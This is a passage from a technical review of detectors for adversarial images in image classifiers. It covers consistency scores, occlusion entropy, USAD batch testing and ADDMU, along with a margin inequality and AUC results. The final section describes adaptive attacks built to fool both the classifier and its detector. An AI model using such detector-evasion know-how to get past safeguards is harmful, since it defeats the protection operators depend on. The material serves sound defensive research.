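ADDMU needs about 110 extra runs of the network for most texts. Yin and colleagues tuned its settings on attacked validation texts but took the settings for two of the rival detectors from earlier papers, which may account for part of ADDMU's lead.

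### What it takes to change a label

The consistency score that Kalita and Singh tested applies a similar idea to images. It makes six altered copies of an image by rotating it two degrees, brightening it, raising the contrast, adding faint noise, blurring it slightly and compressing it as a JPEG. Let S be the share of copies that keep the original label and D the average change in confidence. The score is

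C = ½S + ½(1 − D),

and a low value counts as a sign of attack. If five of the six copies keep their label and confidence changes by 0.08 on average, C is 0.88.

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that explains when this can help. A network's logits are its raw outputs, one per class, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The logit margin γ is the gap between the two largest. Let Δ be the list of changes that an alteration makes to the logits, with length ‖Δ‖. An alteration can change the label only if

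γ ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖.

1. For the label to change, some other class has to catch up with the predicted one. It starts at least γ behind.
2. The rise in that class's logit and the fall in the predicted class's logit must therefore add up to at least γ.
3. Two numbers a and b never add up to more than √2 × √(a² + b²), and √(a² + b²) is at most ‖Δ‖ because a and b are only two of the changes in the list.

With logits of 5, 3 and 0, for instance, γ is 2. Lowering the first logit by 1 and raising the second by 1 makes them tie. That change has length √2, and no shorter change can affect the label.

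With two classes, the predicted class has probability p = σ(γ), so the margin γ can be computed from the model's output. Whether an alteration changes the label depends on this margin and on the displacement Δ. The consistency score can therefore add information only through Δ, and only if alterations move the logits of wrong predictions further than those of right predictions with the same margin.

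When Kalita and Singh grouped clean images with similar margins, the size of the displacement separated errors from correct predictions with an AUC of only 0.515. On the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the consistency score detected ordinary errors with an AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.920 for the maximum softmax probability. Computing the score also took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction in their timing tests.

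An attack inflates an image's margin. Blurring or compressing the attacked image removes part of the perturbation, so its logits move more than those of a normal image with the same margin. Kalita and Singh found these AUCs for separating clean from attacked images, a task at which the maximum softmax probability had failed badly.

| Largest change to a colour value | Consistency score | Consistency, noise only | Mahalanobis distance | Feature displacement |
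|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 4/255 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 8/255 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The consistency score became a worse detector as the attack grew stronger, probably because mild alterations rarely change a prediction with a very large margin. Adding noise alone was nearly useless, probably because a small random step rarely crosses a decision boundary.

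Two detectors that use the network's internal features did better in most of these tests. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Feature displacement, which measures how far the same six alterations move an image's features, had the highest AUC at every limit, so the alterations provide more information than the final label and confidence do.

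Confidence can also be misleading without an attacker. On images with added natural noise, the networks were badly overconfident, and the consistency score had an AUC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's for ranking errors. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, consistency features added more information when the network was more overconfident. But that gain depended on having labelled examples of similar corruption. When Kalita and Singh trained a combined score on all the other families of corruption and tested it on noise, the gain was only 0.002.

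With the inequality, an operator can also use displacements measured on unlabelled normal images to find a margin above which the six alterations will rarely change an image's label. This guarantee held in all 84 runs, but at the 5% level it covered only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for one group of networks. It doesn't extend to attacked images, because the attacker may have caused their large margins.

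### Covering part of the image

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small dark square across an image and run the network with the square at each position. They score the image by the average entropy of these predictions. In their illustration, a network kept recognising a clean photograph wherever the square was, but its confidence on the attacked version often dropped sharply.

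In tests on CIFAR-10 with nine standard attacks, the reported detection accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached 96.5%. The lower figure is weak if half the images were attacked, since guessing would then give 50%.

The score also shares some of the weaknesses of ambiguity-based detection. It averages the entropy rather than the change in entropy that the square causes, so an ordinary image with an ambiguous prediction gets a high score wherever the square is. Li and colleagues attribute the instability of attacked images to their closeness to the decision boundary, but an attack that continues well past the boundary may produce an image whose prediction stays confident when a small part is covered.

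### Testing batches of inputs

Counting ambiguous inputs can reveal a series of attacks, but not if the network misclassifies the attack images with high confidence. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether the network's internal features are distributed differently in a batch of recent images than in a reference set of clean ones.

The method uses two statistics. One compares how widely the features are spread in the two sets of images. The other compares how the features respond when random noise is added to the images. To decide whether a difference is large enough to matter, the method pools the two sets, repeatedly divides the pool at random, and recalculates the difference each time. If the alarm threshold is set so that only 5% of these recalculated differences exceed it, clean batches trigger false alarms at most 5% of the time.

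Earlier tests mostly compared the average features of the two sets and needed large batches. One detected 91% of batches of 100 attacked images, but only 59% of batches of 20. Zhou and colleagues report that USAD detected practically all batches of ten attacked images when the attack could change each colour value by up to 4/255. They report that USAD also did better than earlier tests on mixed batches with as few as 20% attacked images.

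The alarm applies to the whole batch, so the operator still has to find the attacked images in it. The 5% limit also applies to each batch, so an operator who tests 1,000 clean batches a day should expect up to about 50 false alarms. The test detects any change in the features it measures, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a harmless change in the images, which might come from a new camera, can also trigger it.

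### Attacks that take the detector into account

In most of these experiments, the attacker tries to fool the classifier and ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both, so good results against ordinary attacks may not hold against this one.

Kalita and Singh tested the consistency score against an attack that also favoured images whose wrong label would survive the six alterations. When the attack gave this stability a large weight and perturbations were limited to 4/255, the score's AUC fell to 0.09, so attacked images nearly always looked more consistent than clean ones. But only 6% of these attacks changed the network's prediction, compared with 98% when the attack ignored the detector. The AUC of 0.09 therefore mostly reflects images that the network still classified correctly. Among the attacked images, the consistency score still separated wrong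 predictions from correct ones with an AUC of 0.86.

The attacker did better with less emphasis on stability. About 70% of those attacks changed the prediction, and the detection AUC was 0.67, down from 0.81. The test covered four networks and one form of attack, and Kalita and Singh note that a stronger attack might avoid the trade-off. They tested the Mahalanobis distance and feature displacement only against the ordinary attack, so those two detectors may lose their lead against an attacker who knows about them.

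USAD is the only other detector here with a reported test against an attack designed with the detector in mind. Zhou and colleagues state that it remained robust.

The main experiments in *ADDMU* require attacks to cause confident mistakes, but not to keep its two uncertainty measures low. This is a reason for caution, because when Grosse and colleagues attacked Gaussian processes, also requiring low uncertainty hardly increased the size of the changes their attack needed. They used small tasks and a different kind of model, so ADDMU might fare better.

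None of the four attacks that Devos and colleagues used takes OC-score into account, and the attacks on Maverick target a copy of the tree ensemble rather than the autoencoder. To avoid a high OC-score, an adversarial example would have to reach nearly the same leaves as a correctly classified training input from the class the ensemble wrongly predicts. This should usually take a larger change to the input than causing the misclassification alone, but neither group measured how much larger.
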